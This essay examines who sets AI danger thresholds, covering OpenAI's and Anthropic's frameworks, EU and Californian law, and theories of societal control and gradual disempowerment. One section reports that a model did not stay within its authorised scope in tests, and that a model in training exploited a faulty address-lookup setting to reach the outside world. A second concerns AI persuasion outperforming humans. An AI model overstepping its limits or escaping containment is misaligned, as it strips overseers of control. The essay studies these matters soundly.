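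These are large improvements, and OpenAI also uses safeguards besides refusals, such as programs that screen for abuse. It concluded that together these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A test can measure how often a model refuses, but someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and in this case OpenAI's leadership did.

The Critical level therefore sets conditions on a model's release but does not forbid it. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and everyone else a more restricted version. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released a second Critical model, built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers.

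OpenAI can also rewrite the Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company dropped its rule against releasing any model with more than a "medium risk". The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the new one also makes release depend on safeguards. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, the company said it was rewriting the Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were reaching levels the company had imagined in a document written mostly in 2023.

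OpenAI can change its own danger thresholds when a model reaches them, whereas the Reserve Bank of New Zealand cannot respond to inflation above 3 per cent by changing the limit. Revising a rule after the first real case is sensible, but the Reserve Bank does not have that option.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic kept this pledge when it rewrote the policy in 2024 but dropped it in the February 2026 rewrite.

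Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it would delay until its own protections were as good as theirs.

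Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer. If one stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Something similar happened in the shared office when Ruth's machine broke down and the temperature rose almost to Sam's setting. The argument is sound but limited, since every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

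*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post, complained that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, replied to this kind of complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But the company had always been able to revise its policy, and nobody there had orders to refuse, as Odysseus's sailors did if he asked to be untied.

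Anthropic has since changed its thresholds as well as its promises. Version 3.0 included a threshold for AI that could "significantly help" capable teams make biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic replaced that threshold in May 2026. Under the new wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that gave such a team significant help without replacing the specialist would seem to meet the old threshold but not the new one. However, the new threshold is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons that are only about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the new threshold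 is stricter or looser overall.

Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed and poorer tests. That may well be true, but one would also expect an organisation that sets its own deadlines to give such a reason for relaxing one it had missed. The public knows about the missed deadline only because Anthropic disclosed it.

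Anthropic's staff do most of the measuring, and the work is getting harder. In February 2026 the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can now approve the choice of outside reviewers and ask for a review, but its approval is not required for changes to the policy.

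### Thresholds in law

The European Union's legislators set a threshold in the AI Act of 2024. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the dangers and reduce them.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about

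6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, which is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over it. Developers can do this sum before training begins, which is the great advantage of counting computation. The disadvantage is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, so a fixed number gradually stops measuring what the law is about. The Commission can therefore amend the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. It can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk.

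This is the AI threshold most like New Zealand's range, because it is a public number that developers cannot change. But it only determines which companies have duties, not how much risk they may take.

The main guide for that is a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter define their own criteria for an acceptable systemic risk, justify them, and promise not to proceed with a model that fails them. New Zealand would have a similar arrangement if its law required the Reserve Bank to have an inflation target but let the Bank pick the number. The Act still requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can demand further measures or fine a company whose criteria it finds too lax. If the Commission did so regularly, it would in effect be setting the criteria, but if it accepts whatever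 developers submit, they have goal independence with a duty to explain their choices.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, works similarly. Since 2026, developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. GovAI points out that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's law. Legislators made these voluntary commitments legally binding but left the companies to write most of the rules.

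### The White House Accord

The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

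An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own framework, but a company with a lenient framework can pass even a strict audit.

| Threshold or standard | Who set it | Who measures | Who acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's inflation target | Finance minister, until 2019 by agreement with the Bank's governor | Statistics New Zealand | Reserve Bank | Finance minister |
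| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | OpenAI | OpenAI, with expert assessors | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust |
| EU compute threshold | European Parliament and Council | Developers, subject to checks by the Commission | Developers, under the Commission's supervision | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
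| Risk criteria under the EU code | Each developer | Each developer, often with outside evaluators | Each developer, though the Commission can step in | Each developer |
| White House Accord | The White House and six companies | Each company and its auditor | Each company | Any company can stop complying |

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Within a month of launching Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back to meet its own safety standards.

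OpenAI had all the parts of a control loop: a reference value (a model that stays within its authority), a way of sensing the model's behaviour, an error, and a response that reduced the risk to the public. The response also required OpenAI to give up a product it had already scheduled while it was competing with several rivals.

OpenAI had acted similarly a few days earlier. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the outside world. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post, OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,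 put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

OpenAI's decision to give up the release is the best evidence so far that a developer can regulate itself against its own standard, even to its own disadvantage. People who regard the frameworks as mere publicity have to explain that decision. But it is evidence only about regulation. Outsiders don't know how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority or how often OpenAI would have tolerated it, and the company could have relaxed the standard instead of withholding the model. The tests also didn't address whether OpenAI should be building more capable models so quickly.

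### The pace of development as a variable

A danger threshold determines what happens when a model reaches it, but not how fast models should approach it. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" both treat that speed as something people could set. In the essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to do the same.

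People would need to measure the pace of AI progress before they could control it. Anthropic has tried to define a dangerous acceleration in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, developers use three times as much computation in a year and get three times as much from each unit of it, a ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

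Anthropic has had to revise the definition repeatedly. In July 2026 it added that the doubling test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it down enough to keep overall progress at its old rate. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This makes sense if the worry is runaway progress. Someone who worried that people were losing their part in the research would want a different measure, so choosing a measure partly means choosing a goal.

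Somebody would also have to choose the speed, and the people with the most influence over it disagree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Without an agreement, the pace is likely to depend on how hard each side pushes, as the temperature did in Ruth and Sam's office.

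A single developer can slow itself down for a while. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's August measures to Astra and the Hugging Face incident. The company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. But OpenAI itself chose how long the pause would last and the conditions for ending it.

Measurement is the part of Amodei's proposal that has advanced furthest. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, were beginning to assess its models and safeguards from within the company. They may well notice problems that OpenAI's staff miss or would prefer not to report, but they still can't decide how fast the company should go. An agreement among rivals to slow down would give someone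 that power, but it might break competition law unless governments approved it, and the public would have no say in it.

### Whether developers should set the thresholds

The best argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that they know the most. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered in early August what an unreleased model could do. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A legislature that wrote such tests into law would probably choose the wrong ones.

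The companies are also much faster. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra one evening and published it the next day. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, while New Zealand has changed its inflation target range twice in more than thirty years. A rule that takes years to amend could require useless precautions against one danger and ignore another.

Both arguments support instrument independence better than goal independence. Engineers know far more than voters about how likely a model is to help an attacker, but what likelihood is acceptable depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Anthropic says in its policy that it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Debelle and Fischer did not want to leave this kind of trade-off to central bankers, even though central bankers don't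 earn more when they tolerate more inflation. A developer earns more when it releases a model sooner, and it is most tempted to move a threshold when a valuable product has reached it.

This doesn't prove that the companies moved their thresholds for money. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, some of them good, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders largely have to take the motive on trust, because a company would publish much the same document whether it was correcting a badly set threshold or avoiding an inconvenient one.

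Governments could instead set the acceptable risk and leave the methods to developers, as aviation authorities do. Those authorities require catastrophic failures in an airliner to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than one in a billion per flight hour, and manufacturers do most of the analysis. But aircraft engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, while nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a new model will help someone cause a disaster. A government that announced such a figure for AI today would have no equivalent of the price index to check it against.

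An elected government might also choose badly. New Zealand's inflation target range changed in 1996 because two parties needed a coalition, and an American administration that refuses to slow AI development might choose a looser threshold than the companies' own. But voters can remove such a government, which they can't do with Anthropic's board. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it expects to keep revising its own thresholds.

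## Whether a society that only regulates is in control of AI

Suppose a government wrote the developers' danger thresholds into law and enforced them so well that AI did very little harm. Most people would say the country had AI under control. Chin and colleagues regard choosing goals as part of control, so they would first ask whether the country could also choose different thresholds.

### Setting goals and achieving them

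Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone desires. By this definition, nobody controls a fair lottery, because nobody can win it reliably, or the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do.

The definition concerns what people can achieve, so a country can be in control without commanding every AI system. It might fail to stop a model from spreading online and still feed and protect its people. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check, they can no longer reach reliable verdicts, even though AI does not run the courts.

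In a delivery company, the company is the entity that sets a timetable, and the managers, trucks and drivers are the system that keeps to it. The drivers are also entities, since they each have their own goals.

To be in control, an entity must be able to set and reset its goals. Its system needs a working control loop that senses, decides and acts, and enough variety in its responses to deal with disturbances, as in Ashby's law. The people and machines in the system also need goals that fit the entity's own closely enough. Chin and colleagues distinguish the responses a system can make from those it will make. A regulator with the legal power to withdraw any AI model has little effective variety if its officials would never dare use it against a large company.

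The loop, the variety and the alignment of goals only help an entity achieve a goal it already has. An entity can also fail to set goals properly, and Chin and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The failure is complete if a parliament cannot meet at all, perhaps because of a pandemic. It is partial if parliament passes budgets and criminal laws but is deadlocked over AI. It is also partial if an entity sets goals that make later ones harder to set, as when an unemployed man applies only for jobs far beyond his qualifications until he is destitute. The third failure is being unable to change goals. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport and refuses to change his route may miss his flight and lose the whole holiday. A country that cannot amend an outdated AI law has a similar problem.

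### Control of one goal and control in general

Chin and colleagues distinguish being in control of a particular goal from being in control without qualification. They write f(g, s) = yes when goal g is plausible and system s can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of g if it has access to a system s for which f(g, s) = yes. It is in control without qualification if it can set goals freely and f(g, s) = yes for every pair of goal and system it chooses.

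Suppose a country can hold serious AI accidents to ten a year by inspecting companies, and to five a year by licensing them as well, but cannot prevent accidents altogether. It is in control of the goals of ten and five, but not the goal of zero. Suppose also that its constitution fixes the limit at ten and nobody can amend it. The country still has the means to hold accidents to five, but nobody can decide to do so. It is like Ashby's perfect regulator, which can deliver any outcome on a list, but somebody else chooses which.

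The formula alone does not capture this difference. An entity that pursues only one goal, with a system that works, always satisfies it, even if somebody else chose the goal. Chin and colleagues exclude this case in words, by requiring that the entity can set goals freely.

They add that an entity can stay in control of a goal that is no longer desirable, but it then loses control of the higher goal which that goal served. The country presumably limits accidents to keep its people safe. If most of the danger shifts from accidents to fraud, the inspectors may keep accidents below ten while people become less safe. A society that only regulates is therefore in control of its limit, but it may not be in control of the higher goal the limit serves.

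### Two rival views of control

A control engineer could reasonably find this definition too demanding. Chin and colleagues quote a textbook by Doyle and colleagues, in which the objective of a control system is to make an output behave in a desired way by manipulating an input. By that standard, it doesn't matter who desires the behavior. People often use the word this way in ordinary speech, as when they say that a pilot is in control of an airliner even though the airline chose the destination.

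The engineer's narrower meaning of control has practical advantages. Anyone can check whether a variable has stayed within its limits, whereas people may argue for years about who really chose those limits. The narrower meaning also separates complaints about how well a law is enforced from complaints about who chose it. These need different remedies, such as replacing an incompetent inspector in the first case and holding a referendum in the second.

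But the pilot can also divert if a passenger has a heart attack or the runway closes. An airliner whose crew had no authority to divert would be more dangerous, however exactly it held its course. The engineering view adequately explains how the plane holds its course, but it leaves out the authority to change the destination.

According to Chin and colleagues, Lee argued in 2021 that we never had control and so cannot lose it. This is true of absolute control, which Chin's group also consider impossible. But control comes in degrees, and people can have less of it than they used to.

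Watson and Brezovec made a more developed case in 2025, drawing on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who treated social systems as self-producing, much as Maturana and Varela treated cells. On their view, an outsider can only perturb such a system, which then responds according to its own logic. A ministry may ban a chatbot, for example, but the effect depends on how users, companies and courts respond. Watson and Brezovec recommend "attunement", which means studying how a system works and intervening in ways it can absorb.

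Chin and colleagues reply that attunement closely resembles what they call indirect control. The delivery company offers drivers a bonus for punctual deliveries, and the parcels mostly arrive on time even though the company doesn't do the driving. They also argue that without the idea of control, we couldn't distinguish an institution that can steer towards its goals from one that cannot.

This is a good reply about vocabulary, but Watson and Brezovec also make an empirical claim, that interventions in a society seldom have the intended effect. The record is mixed. When the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, many drinkers turned to smugglers and illegal bars, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, producers largely complied, and the layer is slowly recovering. Societies are much harder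 to steer than aircraft, but the ozone agreement is difficult to describe as a mere perturbation.

### Humanity without a central authority

Chin and colleagues use the ozone treaty as an example of a working control loop for humanity. People sensed the damage, decided to ban the chemicals and enforced the ban. But they admit that humanity has no defined center of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another.

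They still count humanity as an entity, because they let an observer infer goals from behaviour. They say, for example, that mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, though nobody set it that goal. This test is too generous. An observer could likewise infer that the goal in Ruth and Sam's office was 22 °C, which was only a virtual reference value. If humanity's goal is whatever it seems to be heading for, humanity will nearly always appear to be in control.

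The ozone treaty avoids this difficulty because governments stated the goal before they reached it. The same is true of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, another of Chin and colleagues' examples. In both cases, though, "humanity" means the governments that negotiated the goals.

Chin and colleagues think that humanity's slowness in changing its goals may be an advantage. They point to the growth of Christianity in Rome during a third-century plague. Christians nursed the sick while others left them to die, and people had time to see which beliefs served them better. They recommend the same patience with goals that AI influences, partly because some people now argue that humanity should let AI take its place. But slow testing works only if conditions stay much the same during the test. The Romans had years to watch their neighbours, while AI developers have revised their own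 thresholds several times in a few months.

### Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an instruction, because people have two kinds of influence and AI threatens both.

Explicit influence includes voting, striking and boycotting a company. Implicit influence comes from the fact that economies and states need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over this work, rulers and firms will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that are funded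 by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

In relative disempowerment, people may still be rich, living comfortably on dividends or government payments while AI systems make most economic decisions. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI operations outbid people for land and energy until many cannot meet their basic needs. A remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them for revenue.

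Danger thresholds might not detect any of this. Every model could stay below its threshold and do what its user asked while people's influence declined. People would keep their own reference values, as Ruth did when the landlord installed his heaters, but their share of the gain would shrink.

Implicit influence is not control in Chin and colleagues' sense, since a baker doesn't set his government's goals merely because it needs his taxes. It is also weaker protection than the argument suggests. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who had almost no say in anything. Conversely, retired people do little paid work but keep their votes, and Norway is a democracy despite its large oil income. Norway is an imperfect counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens, but it does suggest that people who already have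 explicit powers can keep them after the state needs their work less.

Critics have also questioned the argument's starting point, the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that today's institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little or no independent influence on the outcomes. Other researchers disputed this finding, but if it is even partly right, people have less explicit influence to lose than the argument assumes, and less power to resist losing it.

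*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may fail because AI companies need people too, including engineers, investors and customers with money to spend. If disempowerment made most customers poor, the money for better models might run out before the loss of influence became permanent. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that by then AI will do the engineering and AI-run firms will buy from one another. That is possible only if AI companies stop needing people before disempowerment affects those companies, and nobody knows whether events would happen in that order.

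Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much popular culture people still create. These figures would be useful, but they would also make human influence a controlled variable, like inflation, and someone would have to decide how much of it is enough.

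### Three societies with the same low level of harm

Imagine three societies that each allow at most ten serious AI accidents a year, and have each had about eight a year for twenty years. The Inheritors' limit comes from a founding law that has no amendment procedure. The Adopters use whatever limit the developers' association publishes, and their parliament has never had the staff to work out another. The Revisers' parliament lowered its limit from twenty to ten after hearing from developers and victims.

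| View | Inheritors | Adopters | Revisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering view | In control | In control | In control |
| Chin and colleagues | In control of the limit only | In control of the limit only | In control, as far as AI accidents go |
| Watson and Brezovec | Not in control | Not in control | Not in control |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Depends on people's influence | Depends on people's influence | Depends on people's influence |

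An engineer could not tell the three societies apart from the accident figures alone, and on the engineering view there is no need to. Watson and Brezovec would also give the same answer for all three, though they might think the Revisers are better attuned to the people affected.

For Chin and colleagues, the developers set the Adopters' goal, and the Adopters' own inspectors are part of the developers' system. If the association raised its figure to thirty, the inspectors would enforce thirty just as faithfully. Nobody alive can set the Inheritors' goal. The Revisers can set their own goal, so they control this part of their affairs, even if their parliament is deadlocked about everything else.

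Kulveit and colleagues would need to know how much each society still relies on its people. Suppose the Inheritors still do most of their society's work and staff its police and army, while the Revisers live on payments from a tax on AI companies and AI systems do nearly everything. The Inheritors might then have more influence over their future, despite having a limit they cannot change. Chin's group could partly accept this. If the AI companies could safely ignore the Revisers' parliament, the Revisers could still set goals but would lack the means of control.

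Suppose that AI companions begin to leave many teenagers unable to make friends. This harm doesn't count as an accident, so the count stays at eight in all three societies. The Inheritors cannot add the new harm to their law. The Adopters have to wait for the developers' association, whose members sell the companions. The Revisers can change what they count, though they may choose not to. For twenty years it made no practical difference who could change the limit, but it matters once the limit no longer covers what people care about. This is the best reason to use Chin and colleagues' meaning of control for societies and keep the engineer's meaning for machines.

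An engineer could say that the Revisers have another loop, which adjusts the limit to keep something like public welfare high. Chin and colleagues allow for this, since setting a goal at one level is also a decision at the level above. But the added loop brings back the regress that Ashby and Powers faced, because somebody still has to decide what counts as welfare.

Real arrangements for AI often resemble the Adopters', because laws in California and the European Union leave developers to write many of their own safety rules. But legislators in both places could replace those rules, which the Adopters' parliament would not know how to do.

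### Inherited goals and the power to revise them

The Revisers did not invent their values either. Chin and colleagues accept that people's goals rest on beliefs and values they may never have consciously chosen, and that later generations usually inherit a government instead of designing one. If being in control required originating one's own values, no one would be in control, just as Samuel's argument about machines would imply that no one has a will.

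Whether people can revise a goal is a better test of control than where the goal came from. A woman raised as a vegetarian may reconsider at thirty and decide to stay one. Her diet still came from her parents, but it is now also her decision. Chin and colleagues similarly say that society shapes an individual's goals but the individual ultimately ratifies them. By this test, the Inheritors would be in control if they had a workable way to amend their law and voted every ten years to keep the law.

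It is hard to know whether people have a power they never use. Americans can amend their Constitution, but an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The latest amendment, which Congress proposed in 1789, took effect in 1992. An investigator could ask how long a revision takes, who can block it and whether any recent proposal came close to passing. The answers would show how far people can revise the goal, which is more informative than a yes or no.

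A power to revise can also be too easy to use. Chin and colleagues warn of goals that drift, as when researchers who set out to publish good work end up trying to publish a lot. A parliament that raised its accident limit whenever a company complained would pass the test of revision but soon have no real limit. People sometimes make a rule hard to change for this reason. The people who wrote Germany's 1949 constitution had lived through Nazi rule, and they prohibited any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity. They gave later parliaments less control over one rule to protect a higher goal.

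We should therefore ask whether people can revise a limit when it stops serving their purposes, and keep it when somebody merely finds it inconvenient. They will judge this by inherited values, but they can examine those too, a few at a time.

### AI's influence on what people want

Suppose the Revisers vote to raise their limit from ten accidents to a hundred, after years in which AI systems selected their news and answered most of their questions about politics. They followed the proper procedure and sincerely wanted the change, but it is less clear that they set the goal themselves.

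Recent experiments give some support to this worry. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative, and the change lasted after they returned to a chronological feed. In debates organised by Salvi and colleagues, the AI model GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic demographic details about the person it was debating.

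These results show that AI can change opinions, but not that people lose the ability to change them back. Winning one debate is also much easier than controlling what a nation wants for decades.

People have always learned many of their wants from those around them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Influence alone therefore cannot disqualify the Revisers' vote, because it would disqualify every other vote too.

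AI's influence is more troubling when it comes from only a few sources. A newspaper reader in 1900 could usually buy a rival paper. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market through which businesses connect their software to language models. If those companies' models shared a bias, it could reach most of the population, including the journalists and officials who might otherwise have noticed it. Asking people what they want would not reveal it either, because, as Chin's group point out, a person whose goals have drifted in this way experiences the new goals as his own preferences.

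This is awkward for Kulveit and colleagues, who judge institutions by how far they satisfy what people want. A landlord whose tenants want their flat at 20 °C could meet that standard by heating it or by persuading them that they like 15. The abstract of the original paper says that society's need for human participation aligns it with human "interests", but the conference version, *Position*, says "preferences". "Interests" is better here, because a persuasive system can change people's preferences without improving their health or safety. But somebody has to judge what people's interests are, and that person may be wrong or want power over them.

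Chin and colleagues suggest slowing recommendation systems that are rapidly changing someone's views, and designing feeds to favour posts that appeal across political divides. The Revisers could also delay their vote for a year and ask a randomly chosen group of citizens to study the question without AI. If the group also wanted a limit of a hundred, that would be some evidence that the public had good reasons, but not conclusive evidence, because the members would bring their existing opinions with them.

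### Goals that AI drafts

AI can affect a goal more directly if people ask it to write one. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians may increasingly consult AI about which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says, while remaining formally in charge. Ministers already sign laws that officials draft, but a minister can question the official or consult another, and the official also has to live under the law.

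According to Chin and colleagues, companies increasingly adopt strategic plans written by AI systems. These systems tend to favour goals that are easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue or market share. A company that accepts their suggestions may gradually abandon its real priorities without ever making a clearly wrong decision. This fits von Foerster's warning that people who do not state their own purposes are likely to get somebody else's.

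Human approval is a poor safeguard if people do not look at what they approve. On 18 May 2026, the anniversary of a 1980 massacre of pro-democracy protesters in Gwangju, Starbucks in South Korea advertised a tumbler that it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the victims. Chin and colleagues write that, according to the company's investigation, an AI tool wrote the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some reportedly signed without opening the attachments. Staff reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The public noticed at once, and the chief executive lost his job. A badly chosen accident limit would cause no such outcry on the day parliament adopted it.

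Chin and colleagues recommend letting AI help to set routine goals, which people can check quickly, and restricting it to analysis when an organisation chooses its highest goals. This is sensible, but analysis is not fully neutral because, as Vickers argued, people's standards affect which facts they notice. An AI system that reports the cost of every delayed product but leaves out the lonely teenagers influences the choice of limit, even if it doesn't propose one.

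AI could also make the Revisers better at setting goals. It could search medical records for harms that the accident count misses, compare the limits in other countries, or help thousands of people deliberate together. Much depends on whether the Revisers could still set goals without it. Chin and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Fractions are much simpler than legislation, so this is only weak evidence about parliaments. But if the Revisers had AI draft every limit for twenty years, they might have nobody on their staff who could write a different one. They would then be in the Adopters' position, even though their constitution still gave them the power to revise.
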